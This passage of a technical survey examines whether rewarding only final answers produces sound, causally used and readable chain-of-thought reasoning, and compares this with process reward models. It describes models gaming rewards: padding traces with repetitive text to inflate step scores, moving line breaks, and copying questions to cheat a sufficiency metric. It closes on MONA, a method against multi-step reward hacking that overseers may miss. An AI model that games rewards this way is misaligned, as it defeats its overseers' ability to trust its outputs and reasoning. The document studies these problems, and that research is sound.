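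Suppose a model is asked how many days there are from 20 February to 5 March 2024, and the right answer is 14. Its reasoning is *correct* if the steps are valid, as when it counts nine days to 29 February and five more to 5 March. Reasoning that assumes every February has 29 days also gives 14, but it is incorrect. Reasoning is *causally important* if the answer depends on it, and unimportant if the model would have answered 14 whatever it wrote. Reasoning is *readable* if someone else can follow it. Reasoning in a private shorthand could be correct and causally important but unreadable. The reward depends only on whether the answer is 14, so it can affect these three properties only indirectly.

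### What DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from January 2025, is the classic example. Its developers skipped the usual stage of imitating worked solutions because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model explored. The prompt asked only for reasoning followed by an answer. The traces grew longer and began to include self-correction. *DeepSeek-R1* quotes an intermediate version of the model solving an equation with nested square roots. Partway through, the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started checking its work from the beginning. The word "wait" suddenly became more common at about that stage of training.

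It is hard to say how much of this the reward created. The base model had already been trained on a lot of mathematical reasoning, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, and it wrote similar phrases before any reinforcement learning. The developers also doubled the length limit to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 of the 10,400 training steps, and both response length and accuracy jumped at that point.

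R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read because it mixed English and Chinese. To avoid this in its successor, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek collected thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style and first trained the base model to imitate them. The resulting model scored 59.0% on the AIME competition problems, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero. Reinforcement learning with an added reward for keeping to one language raised the score to 74.0%, and the finished model reached 79.8%. The finished model was therefore more readable and slightly better on AIME, but it did worse than R1-Zero on some other tests, including one of graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.8%). R1 also had more stages of training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of making the reasoning readable.

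All of these scores are for answers, so they don't tell us whether the reasoning behind the answers was sound.

### Why right answers might favour sound reasoning

The argument that it should be sound starts from a simple assumption, which is that correct reasoning leads to a right answer more often than incorrect reasoning does. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, work out what follows under GRPO. Let $\alpha$ be the chance of a right answer after correct reasoning, $\beta$ the chance after incorrect reasoning, and $p$ the share of attempts with correct reasoning. In a large group of attempts, the average advantages are

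$$\text{correct reasoning: } \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{incorrect reasoning: } \frac{-p\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If 30% of attempts reason correctly, with $\alpha=0.9$ and $\beta=0.2$, correct reasoning gets an average advantage of about 1.0 and incorrect reasoning about −0.4. Training therefore favours correct reasoning, although the reward never looks at it.

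The result depends almost entirely on this assumption. The same algebra applies to any feature of a trace that correlates with right answers, and Wen and colleagues use it to explain why training favours long traces. The assumption also averages over all incorrect reasoning, so if one shortcut usually gives the right answer, training reinforces that shortcut even while it discourages incorrect reasoning overall. Wen and colleagues accept that the assumption can fail in this way when a base model has learned misleading associations.

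To test the idea, they needed to count sound solutions separately from right answers. The usual measure, Pass@K, is the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts gives the right answer. Other researchers had found that a base model often catches up with its RLVR-trained version on this measure when $K$ is large, and concluded that training only makes existing solutions more frequent. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the base model's successes were lucky, so they defined *CoT-Pass@K*, which counts an attempt only if its reasoning is also right. If $D$ of $G$ attempts pass on both counts, then

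$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1-\binom{G-D}{K}\Big/\binom{G}{K}.$$

With four attempts, two right answers and only one sound solution, Pass@2 is 0.83 and CoT-Pass@2 is 0.5.

The team compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by DAPO, using an 8-billion-parameter model to check each trace several times. On AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, the base model caught up on Pass@K, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K up to 1,024 attempts. The difference was small on two easier benchmarks, perhaps because the base model could already solve those problems with correct reasoning. Minerva, which includes many physics questions, showed no improvement. These results depend on the checker, and the team confirmed its verdicts by hand only for some of the hardest problems.

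The team also repeated the training to see when the reasoning improved. The share of right answers with sound reasoning began to rise within the first few updates and kept rising, but slowly. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, yet a substantial fraction of those responses still contained flawed reasoning. We would expect this because GRPO provides no training signal on a question once every attempt at it passes, even if some of the reasoning is flawed.

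### A task where training must find the steps

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, drop the assumption that correct reasoning leads to right answers and derive the result from the training process itself, but only for a very small model and a very simple task. The input is two separate chains of points, with the links listed in any order, and a starting point on one of the chains. The model has to name the last point of that chain. It may name other points along the way, and it gets a reward of 1 if the first endpoint it names is the right one.

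Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve every size of this puzzle in a single pass, so the intermediate steps are necessary. But they needn't be efficient. The model gets the same reward whether it follows the chain link by link or moves back and forth any number of times before finishing at the right end.

Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that training still finds the direct walk if enough of the training puzzles start near the end of a chain. The training time needed grows with the square of the chain's length, and the trained model also solves longer puzzles. If every puzzle starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from its end, the model's behaviour stays almost unchanged for a training time that grows exponentially with the chain's length.

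The reason is that an untrained model sometimes jumps to a random point, after which it is equally likely to finish on either chain. Suppose it jumps at 10% of its steps. It then completes a 3-step walk without jumping 73% of the time, so a slightly stronger tendency to step forward noticeably improves the results. For a 100-step walk, the rate is about 0.003%, so the same improvement hardly changes the reward, and the policy gradient is close to zero.

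The proof covers a single-layer model with simplified attention. The model must start with a slight preference for going forwards over backwards, so training amplifies an ability that is already weakly present. The model can output only the names of points, so its traces are automatically readable. The proof therefore doesn't show whether training would keep traces readable in a model that could choose its words freely.

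The need for easy examples carried over to a language model. Ran-Milo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to solve systems of equations, rewarding only the answer and its format, and tested it on problems of difficulty 15. Training only on problems of that difficulty gave 52.9% accuracy. An even mix of difficulties from 1 to 15 gave 96.2%, and an easier mix from 1 to 10 still gave 91.6%. In a version where the equations formed a single chain, a language model classified 98 of 100 correct solutions as tracing the chain back from the target and then calculating forwards.

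### Answers that don't depend on the reasoning

The chain puzzle was chosen because one pass can't solve it. Yu and colleagues looked at a wider range of tasks and measured whether the trained model used its reasoning. Their first measure, *Causal Importance of Reasoning* (CIR), cuts a trace off after $k$ of its $T$ tokens and forces the model to answer. Let $p_k$ be the probability the model then gives to the answer it originally reached, and $p_T$ the probability after the full trace. CIR is the average difference between the two:

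$$\text{CIR}=\frac1T\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k, p_T).$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two yes-or-no distributions with those probabilities, and is zero when the probabilities are equal. If the model assigns its answer a probability of 95% throughout the trace, CIR is 0. If it assigns the answer 5% for the first half of the trace and 95% for the second, CIR is about 0.36, using base-2 logarithms.

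Their second measure, *Sufficiency of Reasoning* (SR), tests whether another model can get the answer from the trace. They delete the answer from the trace and give the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise.

Neither CIR nor SR measures whether the reasoning is correct. A mistaken trace that misleads the model can have a high CIR, and a trace that clearly leads a reader to a wrong answer has an SR of 1. CIR can also be low when the model reaches its answer in the first few lines of the trace and uses the rest to check it.

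Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles that a program can generate and check. Accuracy improved, but CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. On 18 tasks CIR ended below 0.1, so the answer was largely fixed before the reasoning began. The model's traces for matrix puzzles shrank to general plans without worked steps, which resembles template collapse. In one run, after a Llama model of similar size was trained on a number-placement puzzle, its traces consisted of the words "reasoning process here", copied from the prompt's instructions.

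A low CIR shows that a model doesn't use its reasoning, but being trained to reason might still have made it more accurate. To check, the researchers trained a second set of models to answer directly. On tasks where both CIR and SR ended below 0.15, the reasoning models were on average about 5 points less accurate than the direct-answer models. On tasks where at least one measure ended high, reasoning raised accuracy by 18 points. So on the first group of tasks, the models neither used their reasoning nor needed it to reach their final accuracy.

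The exceptions were tasks on which accuracy rose by more than 50 points, where both measures reliably went up. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy also rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Tasks with low CIR or SR before training tended to end low.

### Two ways to make a model use its reasoning

Yu and colleagues tried to fix the problem on eight tasks where both measures had ended near zero. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the small model to imitate the reasoning, but not the answers, in solutions written by OpenAI's o3-mini. The figures below are approximate values at the end of training.

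| Solutions imitated first | CIR | SR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 | 30% |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 50–63% |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 50–63% |

Even 2 or 8 solutions raised both measures somewhat. Without any, the model had ended up answering directly and got about 30% right. The gain shows that better reasoning could improve accuracy on these tasks, but training on answers alone hadn't produced it. Part of the gain may also come from methods the model learned from o3-mini's solutions.

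The other remedy adds CIR or SR to the reward for a right answer, with equal weight, and needs no model solutions. Rewarding either measure generally raised the other, and accuracy stayed about the same. The obvious way to cheat on SR is to copy the question into the trace, which gives the reader the question in both conditions. SR still rose when the researchers removed restatements of the question before measuring it. But the wording of the traces became less varied, and the extra rewards didn't reliably help on tasks where the model initially got almost no answers right.

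These extra rewards depend on the trace, so they are not outcome supervision. Process reward models go further and grade each step. The extra rewards also show that a model can use reasoning it doesn't need. With a CIR reward, a model can learn to base its answer on its reasoning even when it could have answered the question immediately. Its accuracy stays the same, but its trace becomes more useful for finding out where the answer came from.

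### Invalid steps that still help

A model can also depend on reasoning that is wrong. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) tests this with iGSM, a set of artificial school mathematics problems in which a program can check every step of a trace against the quantities that step should use. The paper's models have 124 million parameters and were trained to imitate traces, so the results show how far a model can depend on incorrect reasoning, but not what effect an outcome reward has.

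Models that learned from valid traces almost always wrote valid traces on problems of up to 15 operations, the range they had trained on. At 23 operations they got 58.0% of answers right, and 31.6% of those right answers came with invalid traces. More than half of the invalid traces had the correct form and arithmetic but included a step that used quantities it shouldn't have depended on, which someone skimming the trace would probably miss.

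The team then trained models on deliberately damaged traces:

| Traces used in training | Right answers, up to 15 operations | Right answers, 23 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 58.0% |
| 10% shuffled | 99.9% | 60.1% |
| From unrelated problems | 81.7% | 17.4% |

Always answering zero would score about 15%. Neither model trained on damaged traces ever wrote a valid trace, but the checker rejects small departures from the expected form, so "invalid" covers anything from a scrambled sentence to a real error of logic. The model trained on unrelated traces solved most short problems, presumably without using what it wrote, and failed on long ones. The model trained on slightly shuffled traces did as well on long problems as the model trained on valid traces. Its scrambled text must have helped, since the other model's irrelevant text didn't.

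### When does a right verdict require checking the steps?

Outcome rewards seem to improve reasoning in some settings but not in others. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) offer conditions that might explain the difference in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*. Their model reads a solution it didn't write, thinks about it, labels each step as valid or not, and judges whether the final answer is right. The reward depends only on that final judgment.

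Let $D$ be whether the solution's answer is in fact right, $Y$ the true validity of its steps, $R$ the model's internal representation of the problem and solution before it starts thinking, and $Z$ the thoughts it writes. Let $P_e$ be how often its verdict is wrong. Fan and colleagues prove that

$$I(Z;Y\mid R)\ \ge\ H(D\mid R)-H_b(P_e)-H(D\mid Y,R).$$

The left side is the information the thoughts carry about the steps, beyond what $R$ contains. On the right, $H(D\mid R)$ is how uncertain the result is before any thinking, and $H_b(P_e)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $P_e$. $H(D\mid Y,R)$ is how uncertain the result would still be if one knew which steps were valid.

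The proof has two parts. A model with few wrong verdicts must have got rid of most of the uncertainty about $D$, and whatever $R$ didn't supply must have come from $Z$. If the steps nearly determine the result, information about the result is also information about the steps. With made-up numbers, in bits:

| Situation | Uncertain before thinking | Lost to wrong verdicts | Left open by the steps | Guaranteed information |
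|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to judge at a glance, 5% errors, tight link | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.61 |
| A shortcut predicts the result 90% of the time | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| The verdict is wrong 30% of the time | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| The steps say little about the result | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.11 |

The guarantee is substantial only if there is no shortcut, the verdicts are mostly right, and the result depends closely on the steps. When the number in the last column is small, the model's reasoning may still use the steps, but the reward doesn't require it.

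The guarantee is also modest at best. The result is a single yes or no, so the right side can never exceed one bit, while describing which steps of a ten-step solution are valid may take several. More seriously, the text of a mathematical solution determines whether it is right, so if $R$ preserves the whole text, $H(D\mid R)$ is zero, however much work it would take to find the mistake. Entropy measures missing information, not missing computation. Fan and colleagues justify their assumption by the limits of a single pass, which is a reasonable intuition, but the formula doesn't measure those limits. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the bound.

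Training on only 3,200 labelled solutions raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score for finding the first error in mathematical solutions from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. Training hardly improved the step labels of a related model that did not write out its thoughts. In agent tasks, where an attempt can fail because the agent never took a necessary action rather than because it took a bad one, accuracy at finding the first error rose by only 2.5 to 5.4 points on average. When Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its verdicts on whether solutions were correct improved quickly, but its ability to locate errors peaked early and then declined. They suspect that the model had learned a shortcut for telling that a solution was wrong without finding where.

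### Do these conditions reconcile the two cases?

We can loosely apply the same conditions to a model that solves problems itself. Here, a shortcut is a way to answer without working through the steps, and the link between the steps and the answer is tight if bad steps rarely lead to a right answer.

Most of the evidence fits the idea that rewarding only the answer improves reasoning when the model needs sound reasoning to get the answer right. In the chain puzzle there is no shortcut, and training reaches a low error once it includes some short chains. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so few flawed solutions reach the right one by luck, and Wen and colleagues found their clearest improvement there. On the hardest MATH problems, accuracy rose steeply and the model came to rely more on its reasoning. On the ReasoningGym tasks with low CIR and SR, by contrast, models did just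 as well by answering directly. Wen and colleagues still found flawed reasoning on easy training questions that the model could get right whether or not its reasoning was sound.

But whether a shortcut exists can change during training, because $R$ depends on the model's weights. A model may need its reasoning at first and then learn to answer some questions directly, which would weaken the pressure on the reasoning. This could produce the vestigial text discussed earlier.

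The eight repaired tasks are a harder test, because the model ended at about 30% accuracy with reasoning it didn't use, although better reasoning would have made it much more accurate. The conditions describe what must be true of a model that is already accurate, not whether training will make it accurate. We need the other findings for that. Ran-Milo and colleagues' model needed easy examples and a slight initial preference for the right direction, and Yu and colleagues' models rarely learned to use their reasoning on tasks where it had been useless at the start. A mediocre shortcut can stop a model from finding something better because the shortcut, unlike good reasoning, earns reward from the beginning.

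The conditions also explain why a trace causally affects the answer better than they explain why its reasoning is correct. When no shortcut exists, a model has to use its trace to answer accurately, but the scrambled traces in the iGSM experiments show that a trace can be useful without being a valid argument.

### Readable to whom?

Thoughts could meet these conditions while carrying all the required information in a code that only the model can use. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove that rewarding right answers does not limit how far a model's language can drift from human language, whereas imitating a fixed set of examples does. They measure drift as the KL divergence of the model's distribution over traces and answers from that of human writers.

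The proof shows that the reward allows a model to depart from ordinary language, but a model might not do so, because nothing pushes it to. In the experiments, models drifted more under RLVR than under imitation when the task was new to the base model. Separate runs from the same starting point drifted in different ways. One small model trained on school mathematics began to confuse the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it.

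Measurements on larger models are more reassuring. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate traces for *legibility* (whether a person could follow them) and *coverage* (whether they contained all the reasoning needed for the answer). On difficult questions that the models answered correctly, DeepSeek-R1 scored 99.2% for legibility and 98.1% for coverage. As we saw earlier, most of the illegible passages that another researcher reported in R1's traces came from a faulty hosting service. But R1 was trained to be readable, so we can't infer from its scores what a reward for answers alone would have produced.

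A trace can also be easy to read and still leave out too much. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave parts of 84,396 traces to two small models and recorded how often they could finish the problem. Among 12 reasoning models, the more accurate ones tended to write less helpful traces (rank correlation −0.39). OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was the most accurate but came 11th for helpfulness, although Emmons and colleagues had rated its traces 99.7% legible. Its traces are short, and a strong model can skip steps that a weaker one needs. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were exceptions, as both were among the four most accurate models and they came first and third for helpfulness. The 12 models also differ in size and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward.

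Sullivan and Koller use a further theorem to draw the stronger conclusion that any limit on drift also limits the reward a model can reach. They suggest this may explain why R1's language reward lowered its performance. But their measure of drift includes the answers. If people get a question wrong 10% of the time, a model's measured drift from them grows without limit as its own chance of a wrong answer approaches zero, even if every trace it writes could have come from a careful person.

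They acknowledge that the drift can lie entirely in the answers, but respond with the case of problems that people usually get wrong. If a model wrote typical human reasoning on such a problem and then gave the right answer, it would have to be using the words in some new sense. That is true of typical reasoning, but if a few people solve the problem, the model can learn to write as they do, and its traces will be unusual but readable.

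## What changes when the steps themselves are rewarded?

Rewarding only the final answer doesn't discourage flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Grading each step is a more direct way to get sound reasoning. Developers usually use a *process reward model* (PRM) for this, a network that reads a solution and scores each step. An *outcome reward model* (ORM) also reads the solution, but it learns from labels that record only whether the final answer was right.

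### Where do step labels come from?

Uesato and colleagues showed people a school mathematics problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first major mistake. A step was a major mistake if it stated something false, or if the model would have to undo it to reach the right answer. Steps before the mark got the label "correct", and the marked step and all later steps got "incorrect". This produced 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

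Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to harder problems. Their labellers could also mark a step as neutral if it was misleading, or valid but unhelpful. A scorer learns little from obvious errors, so the team mostly showed labellers wrong solutions that its current PRM had rated highly. In a simulation with a large PRM in place of the labellers, selecting solutions this way made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient.

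Labels can also come from the model, through the resampling described earlier, which scores a step by how often continuations from it succeed. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this takes about ten times as many samples per step as sampling only whole responses.

These labels can disagree sharply. Take attempt A at the date repair, and suppose that the agent's chance of success was 0.30 at the start:

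| Step in attempt A | Label based on the first mistake | Chance of success afterwards | Change in that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess about time zones | Incorrect | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| Running the test | Incorrect | 0.30 | +0.05 |
| Leap-year diagnosis | Incorrect | 0.80 | +0.50 |
| Correct repair | Incorrect | 1.00 | +0.20 |

The first kind of label marks down a correct repair because an earlier step was wrong. Cui and colleagues note that a wrong step can also help by ruling out a line of search. These problems matter little for a short solution to a school problem that goes straight to the answer, but they matter a great deal for a reasoning model that tries an idea, drops it and starts again.

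### The first comparisons

Uesato and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a right answer came with flawed reasoning. The model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model picked one.

| Training | Solution picked by | Wrong answers | Flawed reasoning behind right answers |
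|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating people's solutions | Vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcing right answers | Vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating people's solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating people's solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Reinforcing right answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Reinforcing high ORM scores | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcing high PRM scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

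When answers were chosen by vote, the first two models got almost the same number wrong, but the one trained on answers alone reasoned badly much more often. One of its solutions reaches the right answer even though it includes the claim that a man who changes his face mask twice on each outing "goes out 6 face masks every day". The figures for reasoning are rough. The 19.8%, for example, is an average over two raters who often disagreed. Both found a mistake in 7.9% of the solutions, and at least one did in 31.7%.

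The ORM's success surprised the researchers because it had learned only from final answers. Its scores agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time, but with the kind of label it was trained on only 77% of the time. Reinforcing high ORM scores therefore worked much like process supervision. The researchers suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a network than working out the answer. They warn that the result may not hold outside mathematics, where bad steps may lead to highly rated results more often.

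Lightman and colleagues reported the best-known result for process supervision. They fine-tuned GPT-4 to write solutions line by line, sampled up to 1,860 solutions per problem, and used a PRM to choose one. The chosen solution was correct for 78.2% of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from, the PRM got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for an ORM and 61.3% for a majority vote. As in their smaller comparison of judges, though, they used the labels only to select solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. A model trained on a judge's scores can learn to write whatever the judge overrates, while a fixed model would do so only by chance.

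### How models exploit a step scorer

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, saw this happen when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the scores of a conventional PRM. The reward rose quickly while accuracy fell. The model had learned to write very long, repetitive text, and a measure of repetition came close to its maximum.

The standard approach adds up the scores of the steps, which can reward padding. Suppose a process reward model (PRM) gives 0.9 to any line that looks correct. A ten-line solution earns 9, and the same solution with 30 harmless restatements earns 36. This can happen even when the PRM judges every line accurately, since the restatements are correct. If the PRM overrates some kinds of line, the policy can repeat them and the errors add up. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, gives this build-up of errors as the motive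 for PURE, a method that values a step by the lowest score still to come instead of the sum. Extra lines then can't raise the value. But a policy can still learn to write text in which no line scores badly, and Zhang and colleagues note that PURE remains easy to exploit unless training also checks the final answers.

The total reward also depends on how the reasoning is divided into steps. Reasoning has no natural units, so both founding studies treated each line as a step. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the line scores to get a score for the solution. If every sound line gets 0.98, an argument scores 0.82 when written in 10 lines and 0.67 when written in 20. If the scores were added instead, the 20-line version would score twice as much as the 10-line version. A policy trained on such scores can therefore increase its reward by moving the line breaks.

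Zhang and colleagues' own remedy, conditional reward modelling (CRM), ties the step scores to the final result. Let $h_t$ be the probability that step $t$ makes the right answer unreachable, given that it was still reachable before. The reward for the step is

$$r_t=\log(1-h_t), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t=\log\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-h_t).$$

Multiplying the step scores gives the estimated probability that the whole solution is right. No score can exceed 1, so padding can't raise the product. Splitting one step with a 4% risk into two with 2% each leaves the product almost unchanged. A wrong guess also lowers the product only slightly if the model can still recover from it.

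The table shows the percentage of problems solved after training with different rewards. All the models started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the last column averages the six benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues report.

| Reward | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check of the final answer only | 76.2 | 30.0 | 43.7 |
| Conventional PRM only | 71.6 | 10.0 | 36.9 |
| PURE only | 76.0 | 26.6 | 42.2 |
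| CRM only | 77.8 | 43.3 | 48.5 |
| PURE and answer check | 82.4 | 23.3 | 46.7 |
| PRIME and answer check | 81.2 | 26.6 | 44.5 |
| CRM and answer check | 80.4 | 33.3 | 49.7 |

The conventional PRM did worse than checking the answers alone. All three methods that combined step rewards with an answer check beat the check alone on average, though PRIME only barely. AIME 2024 has just 30 problems, so CRM's 13-point lead over the answer check there amounts to four problems. The results measure only answers, so they don't show which method produced the soundest reasoning.

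### Step rewards learned from results

Cui and colleagues' method, PRIME, learns its step rewards from final answers, because any fixed scorer goes out of date as the policy changes and collecting new step labels throughout training would cost too much. It keeps a second copy of the language model, $\pi_\phi$, and gives each token the same kind of implicit reward as DPO, but calculates it from this copy's probabilities instead of the policy's.

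For each batch of problems, the policy writes several responses and a program checks the answers. PRIME trains $\pi_\phi$ so that the sum of its token rewards predicts whether a response is correct. The policy then learns from both the token rewards and the answer check. If the policy produces text that gets high token rewards without correct answers, the next updates to $\pi_\phi$ should lower those rewards.

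Cui and colleagues report that, compared with rewarding only the answers, PRIME needed 2.5 times fewer samples and improved results on hard mathematics problems by 6.9%. They found that updating the scorer during training was essential. In the table above, Zhang and colleagues' comparison of the two approaches shows a smaller gain.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a scorer of this type without the updates, using it to decide which of many unfinished solutions to continue. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 100 samples, the search solved 47.5% of MATH500 problems. An ORM reached 58.1% and CRM 63.0%. Predicting the final result well evidently doesn't guarantee scoring each step well. Human or estimated step labels may not fix this. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which introduced this type of scorer, adding step labels to the outcome data brought no further improvement.

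Many researchers now try to do without human step labels. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes a family of such methods, including FreePRM, which infers step labels from whether the final answer was right. *SPRM* (November 2026) describes a scorer that learns a step's credit only if a separate counterfactual check agrees on whether the step helped.

Frontier developers seem to make less use of step rewards. In early 2025, Cui and colleagues wrote that the leading models relied mainly on outcome checks and hadn't made meaningful progress with step rewards. In 2026, *Monitorability Is Trainable* described a norm of not optimising reasoning directly, which is consistent with that account. Companies publish few details of their methods, but this evidence suggests that step rewards are an active research topic and sometimes a useful addition to an answer check, rather than a standard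 part of training the largest models.

### Can totals teach as much as step rewards?

There is also a theoretical reason to expect that rewarding only outcomes can work well. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) compared learning from recorded attempts that include the true reward of every step with learning from attempts that include only the total reward. They proved that learning a good policy from totals needs no more data, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps, provided that the data *cover* the policies of interest.

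Coverage can be measured at each step or over a whole attempt, and the two measures can differ greatly. Suppose an agent has to repair 20 unrelated files, with a good and a bad option for each, and earns a point for every good choice. We want to evaluate an agent that always chooses well, using recorded attempts from one that chose at random. At each file, the ratio of their probabilities of picking the good option is 2. For a perfect attempt, the ratio is $2^{20}$, or about a million, and the data may not contain a single perfect attempt.

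One might expect totals to be useful only if the data cover entire attempts. But in this example we can compare the average total of attempts that made the good choice at file 7 with that of attempts that made the bad one. The other 19 choices average out, and the difference is one point. Jia and colleagues generalise this. They fit step rewards whose sums match the recorded totals, then use those rewards to estimate the value $J(\pi)$ of another policy $\pi$. With high probability, ignoring constants, the error is at most

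$$|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{N}}.$$

$H$ is the number of steps, $N$ the number of recorded attempts, $|\mathcal R|$ the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ the allowed chance of failure. $C$ is the largest ratio at any single step, which is 2 in the example. The proof relies on different attempts passing through the same situations. If the fitted rewards were too high before a shared situation and too low after it, the errors could cancel in one attempt, but they wouldn't cancel in every combination of the beginnings and endings that meet there. Errors that do cancel in every combination are harmless because they don't affect the value of any policy.

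"Polynomial factors" can still be large. For 20 steps, the $H^{3/2}$ in the error multiplies the number of attempts the guarantee requires by 8,000. Language models also rarely benefit from the smaller ratio, because their state is the whole text so far. The state at the last file therefore records all the earlier choices, and the ratio there is about a million again. Jia and colleagues point this out when they discuss DPO. The theorem still holds in that case, but both of the guarantees it compares are too weak to be useful. The theorem also covers only data collected in advance.

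The theorem's most important assumption for this subject is that the total reward is the sum of the step rewards, so both data sets measure the same thing. But people who label reasoning as sound or unsound add information that checking the answer doesn't provide. The theorem is therefore consistent with Uesato and colleagues' results, where the two kinds of supervision produced similar answers but different reasoning.

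### The claim that step labels need fewer examples

In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon* (May 2026), Guo argues that step labels do have a statistical advantage. Guo states that a learner building a verifier for chains of $n$ steps needs about $n/\ln n$ times as many examples with outcome labels as with step labels. For 20 steps, this is $20/3.0$, or about 6.7 times as many.

Guo's condition for the gap is *chain non-redundancy*, meaning that two models can produce the same distribution of final answers while differing in their intermediate steps. In Guo's hard case, the models have equal overall success rates but differ in which step is most error-prone. Final answers then provide very little information about which step is weak, while step labels show it directly. For Jia and colleagues, these models have the same value, so a learner that only has to find a good policy needn't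 distinguish between them. Their result also relies on coverage, which has no counterpart in Guo's. Both results can be true in any case, because a factor of $n/\ln n$ is smaller than the polynomial factors that Jia and colleagues allow.

The claimed factor needs more support, though. The theorem gives an upper limit on the error with $T$ step-labelled examples and a lower limit with $T$ outcome-labelled ones. With $d$ as a measure of the complexity of the verifiers, they are

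$$\frac{d\,n\ln(T/n)}{T} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{d\,n\ln T}{T}.$$

These differ only inside the logarithm, so they don't on their own imply a gap of $n/\ln n$. Guo also measured a ratio of 4.8 on MATH, where solutions averaged 14.3 steps. The formula predicts 5.4, or 4.1 when corrected for label errors. This is evidence that step labels reduced the number of examples needed in that setting, but a measurement at one average length can't establish how the reduction grows with the number of steps.

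### Chances of success make a poor reward

Jia and colleagues also prove a result about step rewards estimated from continuations. Rewarding each step with the chance of success after it (the $Q$-value) can lead to the wrong policy, while rewarding the change in that chance (the advantage) does not.

Suppose the repair agent first chooses whether to patch the old function or rewrite it, and then finishes the job. A patch works 60% of the time, however the agent finishes it. A rewrite always works if the agent finishes it in one particular way and fails otherwise. Under its current policy, the agent chooses each approach half the time but finishes only 10% of its rewrites the right way. Before it chooses, its chance of success is therefore 35%.

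| Plan | Chance after step 1 | Chance after step 2 | Sum of chances | Sum of changes | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Rewrite, finished the right way | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

An agent that maximises the sum of the chances learns to patch, which is the worse plan. The changes in those chances always add up to the true result minus 0.35, so an agent that maximises the sum of the changes learns to rewrite. This is the reward shaping described earlier, and it works with any policy's advantage, even a bad one's, provided the estimates are accurate. A step reward of this kind speeds up learning without changing which plan is best, even if that plan is best only because the outcome reward has a loophole.

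### Rewarding what an overseer can foresee

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, use step rewards to change which plans the agent learns. Their concern is *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an early action sets up a later one to collect undeserved reward, perhaps in a way that no overseer notices. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action at step $i$ gets credit for its own reward and for all the rewards that follow. Under MONA, it gets credit only for its immediate reward $r^I_i$ and an approval $r^A_i$:

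$$\text{ordinary: } \sum_{j\ge i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r_j \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r^I_i+r^A_i.$$

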